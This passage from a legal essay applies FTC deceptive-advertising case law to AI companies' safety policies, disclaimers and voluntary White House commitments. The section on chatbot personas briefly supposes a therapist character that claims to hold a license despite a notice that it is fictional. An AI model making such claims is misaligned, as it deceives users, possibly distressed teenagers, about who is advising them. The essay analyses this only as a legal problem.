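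Kraft also surveyed people on whether they noticed the disputed claims, and an "insignificant percentage" did. This did not help Kraft, because the Commission thought the claims were apparent from the ads and that Kraft should have known from a steady stream of warnings that its surveys were defective. The Commission separately criticized a Kraft survey on the comparison with imitation slices for offering too few possible answers. A government lawyer with the 24-point result would therefore have a good argument but no official threshold to cite, and the company's best response would be to attack the survey's design.

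### An elastic test

Critics object that the test is too flexible for a company to know in advance what it has claimed. The POM case supports them. The complaint listed 43 ads and promotional items. The administrative law judge found the disputed health claims in 19 of them, four of the five commissioners found false or misleading claims in 36, and the fifth would have found fewer than her colleagues did, though all were experienced officials reading the same material. Judge Manion, concurring in *Kraft*, warned that advertisers will respond by running ads that "say little or nothing about a product". AI developers might similarly replace detailed accounts of their testing with a page about their good intentions, which would leave the public worse informed.

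One reply is that officials mostly disagree about claims that ads only faintly imply. The Commission unanimously held POM liable and said that the 19 ads alone would justify its order. The appeals court added that it would have found those 19 misleading even without deferring to the agency. The order against Kraft also did not push the company toward vagueness. Flaum noted that Kraft could still advertise its calcium by stating that each slice had the equivalent of 3.5 ounces of milk, which is more specific than its earlier ads. An AI company could similarly publish the share of its tests that it runs in isolation.

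The objection still has some force, as Flaum conceded. He thought there was a compelling policy argument for making surveys the norm, and he urged the FTC to settle on a consistent method for them. Three years later, Stolle (1995) proposed in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising* that the agency resolve the question by issuing an interpretive rule.

The FTC may also be losing the deference that courts have given its reading of ads. In *Kraft* and *POM*, the Commission decided what the ads conveyed, and the courts asked only whether substantial evidence supported its decision. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held, in a case about ads for a "free" edition of the tax software TurboTax, that trying a deceptive-advertising claim before an administrative law judge violates the constitutional separation of powers. According to Covington's *Fifth Circuit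 Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), a law firm's summary, the ruling means the FTC must bring such claims in federal court. The decision binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In a federal trial, though, the court would treat the Commission's reading of a safety policy as one side's argument, without deference, so surveys would probably matter more.

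### Claims nobody meant to make

Another objection is that the test punishes companies for messages they never intended to send. POM's lawyers, Goldstein, Citron and colleagues, made a version of this objection in their petition to the Supreme Court. They complained that the FTC had banned truthful content for what it supposedly implied to a "significant minority" of consumers.

Section 5 does not require intent, because a parent who buys cheese for its calcium gets the same false message whatever Kraft intended. The consequences are also usually fairly mild. A company that made an honest mistake may face little more than an order to fix its ads, though the order can be broad and violating it is expensive.

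Companies often find out how people interpret their claims. ABC asked Kraft to substantiate its claims before the ads ran, Kraft's own advertising agency told it to do the same, and a consumer group later warned it that the commercial might be deceptive. Kraft kept running the ads, and an executive recommended leaving the wording alone because sales were growing. AI companies regularly get such feedback from journalists and researchers. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in April 2026 after readers pointed out unclear wording. A company that learns that readers misunderstand its safety page and leaves the page unchanged can no longer claim that the misleading message is accidental.

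### Technical documents and specialist readers

AI companies' best objection is that people encounter a safety policy very differently from a cheese commercial. A viewer sees a commercial for thirty seconds while doing something else, whereas a reader has to look for a twenty-page policy, can take as long as she likes over it and probably knows some of the vocabulary.

The rule on targeted audiences covers much of this. A security engineer would not read "restricted egress by default" as a promise of perfect containment, so a company accused of implying such a promise to engineers would have a good defense.

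But the engineer cannot know whether the company switched the restriction off last week. In the POM case, the Commission faulted the company for omitting facts "that consumers cannot verify independently", and an outside expert cannot independently verify most claims about a developer's internal testing either.

A recent decision suggests that courts will give little weight to an audience's general sophistication. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) considered the FTC's claims that Corpay had falsely promised per-gallon discounts to businesses that bought its fuel cards. Corpay argued that its customers were sophisticated, but according to the legal database Casemine, that argument largely failed and the court treated the net impression of the marketing as decisive. Fuel card buyers have no special expertise in reading technical documents, so the case isn't a close match for a safety policy. But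 it does suggest that a developer could not defend a misleading claim merely by showing that its readers were corporate customers.

The company also does not fully control its audience. If the chatbot's sales page quotes two sentences from the policy, ordinary subscribers read those sentences without the other twenty pages. The sales page is then the communication to judge, and a copy test would have to survey subscribers rather than engineers.

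## When a disclaimer cures a misleading claim and when it does not

If a safety page gives a false impression, the company can delete the misleading sentence or add a qualifying disclosure, which is text that limits the claim so that readers come away with an accurate message. Courts accept that such a disclosure can work, but in most of the leading cases it failed, usually because few people would have read it or because it did not correct the false impression.

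### From Giant Food to Removatron

Giant Food, which ran more than fifty supermarkets in and around Washington, advertised small appliances by putting its own price next to a much higher "manufacturer's list price", such as $35.47 against $66 for a floor waxer. Shoppers testified that they took the list price to be what they would pay elsewhere. But Giant sold a hand mixer with a $21 list price for $13.97, while the highest prices at three large department stores were $16.49, $14.97 and $13.49. A shopper who thought she was saving $7 was saving at most about $2.50 compared with those stores, and one of them charged less than Giant.

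In *Giant Food Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Giant's disclaimer only added to the deception in its advertisements. The disclaimer, printed in small type at the bottom of each advertisement, denied implying that other stores generally charged the list price, then invited readers to use the list prices to compare Giant's prices with "those of others". Some of the FTC's consumer witnesses said they would not normally read such a paragraph, and the rest had read it and found it confusing. The court left open whether small print set apart from the main text could ever correct a deceptive advertisement.

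Later courts cite the rule on disclaimers from *Removatron International Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1989), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Removatron sold a $4,000 machine that sent radio energy down a pair of tweezers to remove unwanted hair, and advertised the results as permanent and "clinically tested". The court wrote that a disclaimer does not protect an advertiser unless it is "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leaves an accurate impression. Citing *Giant Food*, it added that anything less is likely to cause confusion by creating contradictory double meanings.

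The rule goes further than the decision in *Giant Food*. A disclaimer must be prominent and unambiguous, and it must also change what the reader believes. A disclaimer in large, plain type can still fail if people believe the same false thing after reading it.

Removatron's own qualifications failed in this way. The company told buyers that its machine would not work on everyone and that permanent hair removal took several treatments. The court thought the first warning merely stated what everyone assumes about any product. The second told customers when to expect permanent results, so they would still expect them, even though there was no adequate scientific evidence that the machine removed hair permanently.

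AI companies often write general disclaimers such as "no safeguard is perfect" or "our methods are still improving." If the invented chatbot company added one of these to its claim about isolated test machines, readers would still believe that it tested its models on isolated machines. Anthropic's statement that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape" is a better qualification because it limits a forecast about the company's future conduct, which is uncertain.

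The FTC's order against Removatron required a disclosure that the agency thought would work. Whenever the company claimed its machine removed hair, it had to state that no reliable evidence showed more than temporary removal. The statement had to be in type at least as large as the largest in the advertisement, and on the first page of any longer document. The requirement lasted five years, and Removatron could avoid it by dropping the claim.

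### Fine print on the back of a check

Between January 1999 and mid-2000, four related companies mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access to individuals and small businesses. Each contained a check, usually for $3.50, made out to the recipient and attached to a form that looked like an invoice, with columns for an account number and a "discount taken". The companies explained in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the check was agreeing to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 recipients, about 5%, cashed or deposited the check. The companies then added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to these recipients' telephone bills. Fewer than 1% of these customers ever logged on.

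In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a solicitation can mislead through its net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. The companies had sent people checks with a contract on the back, and they argued that the truthful small print protected them. But the front of the check gave the impression of a small refund, so recipients had no reason to look for a contract on the back. The court thought this was so clear that the question didn't need a trial. The trial court had set the compensation for customers at about $17.7 million.

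The government would have a weaker case against a safety policy than it had against the check. Someone who opens a twenty-page document expects it to contain conditions. OpenAI's exception for the conduct of competitors is in ordinary type, eleven pages after the promise it limits. But if the company copies the promise onto a sales page and leaves the exception in the policy, a subscriber has about as little reason to look for the exception as the recipients had to turn over the check.

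### Corpay's fuel cards

Most of Corpay's fuel-card customers were small and medium-sized businesses. One Corpay advertisement offered savings of 5 cents a gallon and named six station brands that accepted the card: Chevron, Texaco, Love's, Pilot, Sinclair and ARCO. An asterisk led to tiny print at the bottom that excluded all six from the discount. Another advertisement offered up to 6 cents a gallon wherever Mastercard was accepted, but the small print limited half of the discount to a selected group of stations.

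Customers saved much less than Corpay advertised. According to the FTC's data analyst, one card with a 5-cent discount saved them an average of 0.1 cents a gallon, another 5-cent card saved them 3 cents, and a card with a 6-cent discount saved them 1 cent. Corpay's head of sales wrote in 2017 that smaller customers had received minimal or no rebates since the start of 2015.

In January 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment that the FTC had won against Corpay without a trial. The court agreed that a disclaimer may sometimes dispel a misleading impression, but found that Corpay's were too small and too vague, and often contradicted the body of the advertisement. Corpay required an account to be "in good standing" without defining the phrase. Its employees used a larger version of the disclosures because customers' copies were so hard to read.

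Corpay also argued that changing rebates is standard practice in its industry. The court replied that what mattered was whether Corpay had changed them without disclosure, and found that it had. An AI company that quietly departs from its safety policy could expect the same reply if it argued that everyone knows such policies change. Corpay's argument that its customers were sophisticated failed largely because it conceded that corporations like Coca-Cola and FedEx, which it had cited as examples, made up at most 10% of its business. A developer that sold only to large banks with their own security teams could make that argument more strongly.

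### Narrowing a claim and contradicting it

A disclosure narrows a claim if a reader who understands both still believes a limited version of the claim, and contradicts it if she has to give up the belief. Corpay's fine print did both in one paragraph. It narrowed the claim by capping the 5-cent discount at 2,000 gallons a quarter, which limited savings to $100, but a customer who noticed the cap would still expect 5 cents off each gallon below it. Excluding the six brands contradicted the claim, because Corpay had advertised those brands as places to use the card.

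FTC staff tell advertisers, "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away." The invented company could narrow its claim by writing, "We run chemical and biological tests on isolated machines. We run other tests on machines that can reach the internet." If it instead kept the sentence that it tests its most capable models *only* on isolated machines and added a note that it may use other machines when schedules require, the note would contradict the claim.

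The distinction depends partly on drafting, since any limit contradicts a claim made without limits. "Save at every station" conflicts with a list of exceptions, while "save at participating stations" does not. If a company printed a contradiction so boldly that everyone noticed it, some readers would end up with the right belief, but others would be left guessing which sentence was true, and under *Removatron* the disclosure has to be unambiguous. Changing the headline is usually easier. FTC staff advise advertisers who are struggling to write an effective disclosure to reconsider the claim itself, which for the invented company would mean deleting the word "only".

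"Up to" claims are harder to cure with a disclaimer because the headline already contains the limit. vLex's *Pity The Poor Disclaimer*, an article for advertisers, reports that the FTC settled an energy-savings case with window manufacturers and then published a study of such claims. The study cast doubt on at least some of them even where a reasonably prominent disclaimer gave the average savings. An AI company that advertises that its filter blocks "up to 99%" of dangerous requests and gives the average nearby could face the same doubt.

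### Placement, wording and timing

In 2014 the FTC sent warning letters to more than 60 companies, including 20 of the country's 100 biggest advertisers, and its staff published guidance on what had gone wrong. The staff asked whether a disclosure is large enough to read, easy for ordinary people to understand, placed where people look, and close to the claim it limits. They refused to set a type size and said a disclosure is clear and conspicuous if consumers notice it, read it and understand it.

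When a website separates a disclaimer from the claim it qualifies, it usually does so with a link. A chatbot company might write "rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities" on its sign-up page and link the last word to a policy that explains which models it exempts. The trial court in *Corpay* ordered the company not to put important terms about its charges behind a link, and to make its internet disclosures unavoidable. *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, notes that the appeals court approved these constraints, which go "beyond the legal minimum", because of Corpay's record. The firm still advises all advertisers not to reveal material terms only through an inconspicuous link or below a "see more" button, and not to qualify a spoken claim only in text. The advice about spoken claims matters for AI companies that sell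 voice assistants.

A disclaimer can fail because of its wording even when people read it. Several connected businesses mailed newspaper readers what looked like renewal notices from their own newspapers, and charged significantly more than the newspapers did. The front of the notice said "Renewal Offer - Not a Bill" at the bottom, which still suggested that the offer came from the newspaper. The back said that the businesses did "not necessarily have a direct relationship" with publishers, although they had none. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Adept Management Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon applied *Removatron* and *Giant Food* and found the disclaimers inadequate. The court noted that "not necessarily" left open the possibility of a relationship.

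Safety policies contain many such words, including "may", "by default" and "generally". These words are honest if the company does not know what it will do, but misleading if it already knows that the exception has occurred. Had the invented company written that staff "may not always" be watching, a reader would probably have imagined an occasional gap, when in fact nobody watched at night. Corpay's ads had a similar defect. Some referred customers to terms that allowed Corpay to reduce its rebates, but the disclaimers gave no notice that it had almost stopped paying rebates to smaller customers.

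Timing matters because people make decisions before they see the terms. From 2014 to 2017, Corpay did not post its terms and conditions online and mailed customers a paper copy after they had signed up. In another case, the Sixth Circuit upheld a ruling against telemarketers of phony mortgage assistance and debt relief. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor quoted Jessica Rich, the FTC's head of consumer protection, welcoming the decision as confirmation that marketers cannot use misleading sales pitches and then bury disclaimers in long documents that customers receive later.

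### What people notice and understand

A disclaimer informs readers only if they notice it and understand it. Cyberspace.com, the largest of the companies that mailed the checks, commissioned a study that tested only understanding. Of 256 participants who read the language on the back of the check, 87.9% understood that cashing it meant buying internet service. The Ninth Circuit gave the result little weight because the study did not examine whether the notices were conspicuous enough for people to see.

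If one recipient in ten had turned the check over and read the back, and 87.9% of those had understood it, fewer than 9% of recipients would have known what they were agreeing to. Perfect wording would have raised that figure only to 10%. Likewise, the exceptions in a safety policy may be perfectly clear to the few subscribers who read that far, but most subscribers would still not know about them.

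In the Corpay case, an FTC expert telephoned customers who had paid various extra fees and asked whether the company had told them about the fees in advance. Only about 7% had learned of all of them before paying, and the share who had learned of a given fee ranged from 6.25% to about 30%. Corpay's experts objected that people may have forgotten, that the questions were biased and gave no explicit option to say they had forgotten, and that participants received $100 and knew the survey was for the FTC. These criticisms are reasonable, and the exact percentages deserve some caution, but emails and customer complaints also showed that salespeople had not mentioned the fees.

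Accepting terms is weak evidence that a customer knows what they say. After the FTC began investigating, Corpay showed existing customers a pop-up with a link to its new terms and a button marked "I agree". By October 2020, 81% had accepted. The FTC asserted that as few as 4% of customers had clicked to view the terms, though Corpay replied that this figure came from incomplete data and a different part of its website. An AI company should not assume that its subscribers know about a limitation just because they accepted terms that contained it.

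Unlike the Cyberspace.com study, a better experiment would let people read the page as they normally do, without pointing out the disclaimer. In the invented company's copy test, 45% of subscribers who saw the misleading page wrongly thought the company tested every model in isolation, compared with 21% of the control group. Researchers could show another 200 subscribers the misleading page with a disclaimer added. If about 23% of them held the false belief, the disclaimer would have removed almost all of the error the page caused. If 40% did, it would have removed a small part at most, and the 5-point improvement would be within the margin of error.

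### Cases in which disclosures helped the defendant

Three debt-negotiation companies advertised on the radio and on their websites that they could eliminate 30% to 60% of a customer's credit card debt in as little as 18 to 36 months. When the FTC sued, the companies replied that reasonable consumers would understand these figures to exclude fees and customers who dropped out, and relied heavily on their disclosures in sales calls and enrollment agreements. The trial court agreed that it should consider everything consumers had learned before buying, and ruled for the companies.

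The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. Financial Freedom Processing, Incorporated* (2013), but the majority called the trial court's legal analysis "dubious". Other appeals courts had held that a seller breaks the law if it uses deception to make first contact with a customer, even if she learns the truth before she signs. The FTC had not clearly raised this argument, despite pointed questions from the judges. It had challenged the finding about what consumers understood when they bought, which an appeals court overturns only for clear error.

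The majority also had difficulty seeing how the websites were not deceptive. Two of the sites stated that most clients completed the programs in 18 to 36 months, when at most 24% did. The court did not publish the opinion as precedent, and a third judge wrote that she was "not so sure" the trial court had misapplied the law. The case gives AI companies some hope that a court will consider full disclosures made before a sale, but it does not make it safe to advertise a false claim and correct it at checkout.

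Defendants have done better with expert audiences. Law Catalog, a publisher of legal treatises, lists two examples. In 1994, a federal court in Connecticut found that drug advertisements aimed at physicians adequately disclosed the drug's limitations because they included the official package insert or directed physicians to it. In a 1999 case from New Jersey, a security company had explicitly disclosed the possible limits of its product to a sophisticated business, and the court found no violation of the state's consumer fraud statute. A safety policy sent to a bank's security team is much closer to these cases than to the check.

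But the seller must direct its claims only to experts. Removatron argued that its only audience was the beauty industry because it advertised in trade magazines. The court rejected this argument because the company also gave its buyers brochures to hand to their clients and advertisements to place in local papers.

The best-known AI case in which warnings helped is about defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff.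 The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's summary that way.

The warnings were part of the reason OpenAI won. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. The warnings met the FTC's criteria fairly well because they appeared in the product Riehl was using and concerned the kind of error that occurred.

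Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman) recounts that he sat on the foundation's board, already knew that chatbots invent things, and knew that the version he was using had been trained on data from before the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons for the ruling, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings.

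The Walters case would not help OpenAI much in a dispute over its safety policy, for three reasons. First, the judge asked what a reader in one journalist's position would believe, while a deception case depends on whether a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled. Second, Walters complained about text that ChatGPT had generated, and a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes gives no reason to doubt what OpenAI's own staff write about how they test it. Third, the decision comes from a trial court in one state, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. A disclaimer that addresses only legal force would not help much either, because it does not change what readers believe about the facts.

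### Product names and chatbot personas

California's case against Tesla concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which the company gave to driver-assistance features that require a human to keep watching the road. A name is difficult to qualify because it appears in advertisements, menus and news stories, usually without the qualification. "Autopilot" is easier to defend, since airline pilots also supervise their autopilots. "Full Self-Driving" is harder to defend because a notice that the driver must supervise the car at all times nearly contradicts the word "full".

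One dispute in *Corpay* was over the company's "Fuel Only" cards, which employees could also use to buy snacks and beer. The company called the label a "misnomer" in its own training slides, and its expert found that 10% of in-store transactions with the cards were for something other than fuel. The court held that the label was false and granted judgment to the FTC without a trial.

Tesla's best argument would be that no owner could stay confused for long, because drivers get warnings in the car to pay attention. Those warnings might keep drivers from relying on the name "Full Self-Driving", but many buyers would see the name before they sat in the car, and under the first-contact rule a later correction comes too late. Adding a limit to the name, such as "supervised", would do more, although "full" would still suggest that the car needs no supervision.

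Some chatbot apps offer characters presented as therapists, next to a notice that the character is fictional. The notice is often plainly worded and close to the claim, so it is better placed than Corpay's footnotes. But "fictional" is ambiguous, and a user may take it to mean that the character's name and life story are invented while still believing that professionals designed or checked the system giving the advice. If the character then claims during the conversation to hold a license, that claim contradicts the notice, and it comes from a character the user may have been confiding in for weeks.

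The older cases about false identity favor the government here. In *Cyberspace.com*, the Ninth Circuit relied on its 1969 decision about a private debt collector whose forms prominently repeated the words "Washington D.C." The FTC found that the forms looked like government demands, and the court upheld that finding although the collector had denied any government connection in small print. The newspaper mailers failed for a similar reason. A company could reply that a chatbot user, unlike the recipient of a debt notice, has chosen to talk to a character in an app. *Walters* gives that reply some support where the user plainly knows how such systems work.

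The disclaimer would be much weaker for a distressed teenager. A disclosure more likely to work for her would read, "You are talking to a computer program. It has no license, and no therapist reads these messages." The company would also have to repeat it when the conversation turned to treatment and stop the persona from denying it.

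## Why disclaiming legal duty does not make a statement true

Corpay's fine print at least described its fuel cards, by disclosing which stations gave no discount. The disclaimer on the last page of the invented company's policy covers only what customers can enforce. It may defeat a contract claim, but deception law concerns what readers believe. A subscriber can believe that the company tests its models on isolated machines while knowing that she could not sue for breach if it stopped.

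Suppose a dealer sells a car with the note "Never been in an accident. This is not a warranty." The buyer learns that he may have trouble getting his money back under the contract, but he has no new reason to suspect an accident. If there was one, the dealer has misled him despite the disclaimer.

The disclaimer can also be legally correct without protecting the company. A policy that creates no duties leaves statutory duties in place, including the duty not to mislead customers. The FTC was never a party to the policy, so the company's refusal to be bound by it does not limit what the FTC can do.

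### The same promise with three footnotes

The invented company's website now carries this sentence: "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before we release them." But the company was behind schedule and skipped the tests on its last two models. The page could have any one of three footnotes, printed directly under the promise in the same type so that every subscriber reads it.

A subscriber who reads "This statement creates no legal obligation" still thinks that the company tests its models, but also thinks she has no legal claim if it stops testing them. If she is suspicious, she may wonder why the company is reluctant to be bound and trust it a little less. But she would not guess that the model she is using went untested.

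A reader who sees "We may change this policy at any time" will think the company might stop testing one day. She may also be more confident than before about what it does today, because a company that reserves the right to change its text seems to imply that it will do so when its practice changes.

The footnote "We did not run these tests on our last two models" corrects the reader's false belief. The page reads oddly because the footnote conflicts with the promise above it, and the company would do better to rewrite the promise. Of the three footnotes, this is also the only one likely to lose the company a sale.

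Suppose instead that the company had tested every model so far and honestly meant to test the next one. The promise would then be true, and the footnotes about obligation and revision would be harmless. If the company dropped the tests a year later, the footnotes would matter, because the dispute would be about what a reader had been entitled to expect in the future. The companies' best reply to a deception claim applies to that situation.

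### Privacy promises and industry codes

The FTC has long enforced statements that companies made voluntarily. No general federal law required most American businesses to post a privacy policy, but many did, and some broke theirs. According to the legal scholars Hartzog and Solove, the FTC's first data-security complaints, in the late 1990s, accused companies of breaking their own promises, usually ones in a privacy policy.

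The agency took the same approach to companies that claimed to follow a voluntary code. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, gives examples in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). Under Safe Harbor and its successor Privacy Shield, both now defunct, American companies could agree to principles for handling personal data transferred from the European Union. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and in 2014 it approved final orders against 14 of them at once. It also challenged claims to follow the advertising industry's own principles. Rich cites a 2012 case that Google paid $22.5 million to settle and a 2023 case against GoodRx, which handled sensitive health information.

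Joining these programs was voluntary, so a company did nothing wrong by staying out. The violation was telling customers that it followed the principles when it didn't, which is a false statement of present fact.

In January 2024 the FTC applied this reasoning to companies that sell access to AI models. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's warning that such companies must honor commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", including in promotional materials and terms of service. In a footnote, the FTC counted small businesses and enterprise users as customers, along with consumers. The warning appeared in a non-binding blog post and concerned promises about data, such as a promise not to train models on customers' files. But the reasoning does not depend on the promise being about data.

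### Gateway Learning changes its policy

Gateway Learning sold reading and math products for children under the name Hooked on Phonics. On its website, it told parents that it did not sell, rent or loan their personal information without their explicit consent, and that it gave no information about children under 13 to anyone for any purpose. It also promised to announce material changes to this policy on the site or by email and to let customers opt out.

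According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), Gateway began renting its customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and purchase histories to marketers in April 2003, along with the age range and sex of their children. The old policy stayed online for more than two months. On June 20 Gateway posted a new one, which allowed it to share names, addresses and telephone numbers with "reputable companies", and did nothing to draw attention to the change. The new policy still contained the promise about children. Gateway suspended the rentals, which had earned it about $4,608, around July 1. On July 17 it revised the policy again and added the date to the link.

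The FTC alleged that Gateway had falsely said it would not rent customers' information without consent, would not share information about young children, and would notify customers of material changes to its policy. The third statement came from the clause in which Gateway reserved the right to change that policy. The complaint does not allege a contract, or that any particular parent had read the policy.

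The FTC also alleged that Gateway had engaged in an unfair practice by applying its new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Chief Marketer's *Gateway Learning Settles Privacy Charges* calls the combination of deception and unfairness charges unusual. It cites Rich, then an assistant director in the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that deception was the more common charge in privacy cases. The FTC announced the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy.

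Gateway settled and paid the $4,608 to the Treasury under an order described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004). For twenty years, the order barred Gateway from sharing information collected before June 20, 2003, or applying any later material change to information it already held, unless the customers concerned opted in. That was stricter than Gateway's own revision clause, which offered only notice and a chance to opt out. An order can require more of a company than the law requires of others, but this one is still a warning to companies that think a revision clause lets them change anything they like.

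The deception charges apply easily to the invented AI company. Like Gateway in April 2003, it changed its practice and left the old text online. The unfairness charge fits less well, because Gateway's customers had given it information they could not take back, whereas a subscriber who dislikes a new safety policy can usually cancel. The charge would fit better if she had paid for a year in advance, or had uploaded confidential files in reliance on the old policy's statements about security.

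FTC officials addressed AI companies on this subject again in February 2024. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes them as saying that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege". It also mentions a 2023 case in which the FTC accused 1Health, a genetic testing company, of failing to tell customers or get their consent when it expanded the kinds of third parties it could share data with.

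### What the settlements are worth

Rich concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide whether the FTC read a voluntary promise correctly. A settlement doesn't show that the FTC was right, because a company may settle only to avoid the cost of a trial. Gateway paid $4,608, surely less than a trial would have cost.

Wyndham, the hotel group, was one of the few companies to resist. The FTC sued it over three data breaches that, according to the complaint, exposed more than 619,000 payment card numbers and led to more than $10.6 million in fraud losses. The agency alleged that the security promises in Wyndham's privacy policy were deceptive. Many Wyndham-branded hotels belonged to franchisees, and the company replied that the policy expressly disclaimed responsibility for their data security and applied only "to the extent we control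 the Information".

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2014), a federal trial court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case. Lathrop GPM's *Court Holds That Franchisor May Be Liable for Data Breach* reports that the judge rejected the disclaimer argument and focused on the same policy's statements about the importance of protecting customers' privacy. Another law firm's account, *Wyndham Hits a Wall in Challenge to FTC Data Breach Authority*, adds that the judge relied on what a reasonable customer would have understood.

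Wyndham's disclaimer was better than a bare denial of legal obligation because it concerned a fact, namely whose computers the promises covered. A customer who understood it would have known to be more careful at a franchised hotel. The court still did not dismiss the case, so a company that disclaims only legal duty should not expect an early dismissal either. But a judge must accept the FTC's allegations as true at that stage, and Wyndham might have won at trial. It settled on the unfairness charges instead, as National Law Review's *Wyndham Settles Federal Trade Commission Charges* explains. No court made a final ruling on the privacy policy.

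The ruling does give the earlier settlements some weight. Wyndham argued that companies could not know what the law required because the FTC had never issued rules on data security. The judge answered that the FTC's public complaints and consent agreements gave some notice, and that Wyndham had referred to "industry standard practices" in its own privacy policy. The judge wrote that an agency's rulings and opinions do not control a court, but that courts may properly look to them for guidance. That part of the opinion was about unfairness, though the same reasoning would probably help the FTC in deception cases.

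### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Advocacy groups called them a good first step and asked for something enforceable. Rich's article, published four days later, argued that the commitments were already enforceable.

Rich wrote that senior officials of each company had publicly agreed to principles that the White House had published, and that at least some of the companies had then posted the commitments on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise it made to consumers in any medium. As for the wiggle room in words like "developing" and "prioritizing", Rich wrote that the FTC would look at what they conveyed to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". She thought at least two commitments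 were specific enough to enforce immediately: to test models internally and externally for a list of risks, and to report systems' capabilities and limitations publicly.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that these were promises to consumers. An executive at the White House is speaking mainly to the government and the press. The company web pages therefore matter a great deal, because a customer might see them and a court could more easily treat them as commercial speech.

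The scope of the commitments, which Rich did not discuss, may strengthen her case. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. A company could have released a weaker model without testing it and still met its commitments. Someone who had read only that leading AI companies had promised to test their products would not have known about that limit, much as Corpay's customers did not know which stations the asterisk excluded.

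In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 kept the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and awarded a point if a company's own published documents showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 76% of the time, and took their disagreements to the whole team. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

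A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient evidence in what companies had published by the end of 2024, so it does not establish a broken promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, and a company with good security has reasons to keep its methods private. An FTC civil investigative demand, which can compel documents before a lawsuit, could show which zeros reflect real failures.

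Silence is better evidence of a broken commitment when the commitment is to public reporting, because a company can only keep that promise by publishing something. The researchers judged that OpenAI missed two of the reporting items, on its models' limitations and on their appropriate uses. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

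Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend that future commitments be precise and that companies publish evidence of what they did. Both changes would also make a deception case easier to prove, so a company's lawyers might prefer vague wording regardless of what its safety staff want.

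### The 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The newspaper reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, but Trump called it "morally binding".

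The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behavior and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

The accord's lack of legal force has the same effect here as the footnote about legal obligation. A customer who hears of it learns that she can't sue to enforce the accord, but not whether Google has hired an auditor. "Morally binding" would, if anything, raise her expectations, because people use those words for promises that it would be wrong to break. The phrase is Trump's, so the companies could disown it more easily than the text they signed, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. The signatories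 write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" regardless of whether the law requires it, which is close to the opposite of a disclaimer.

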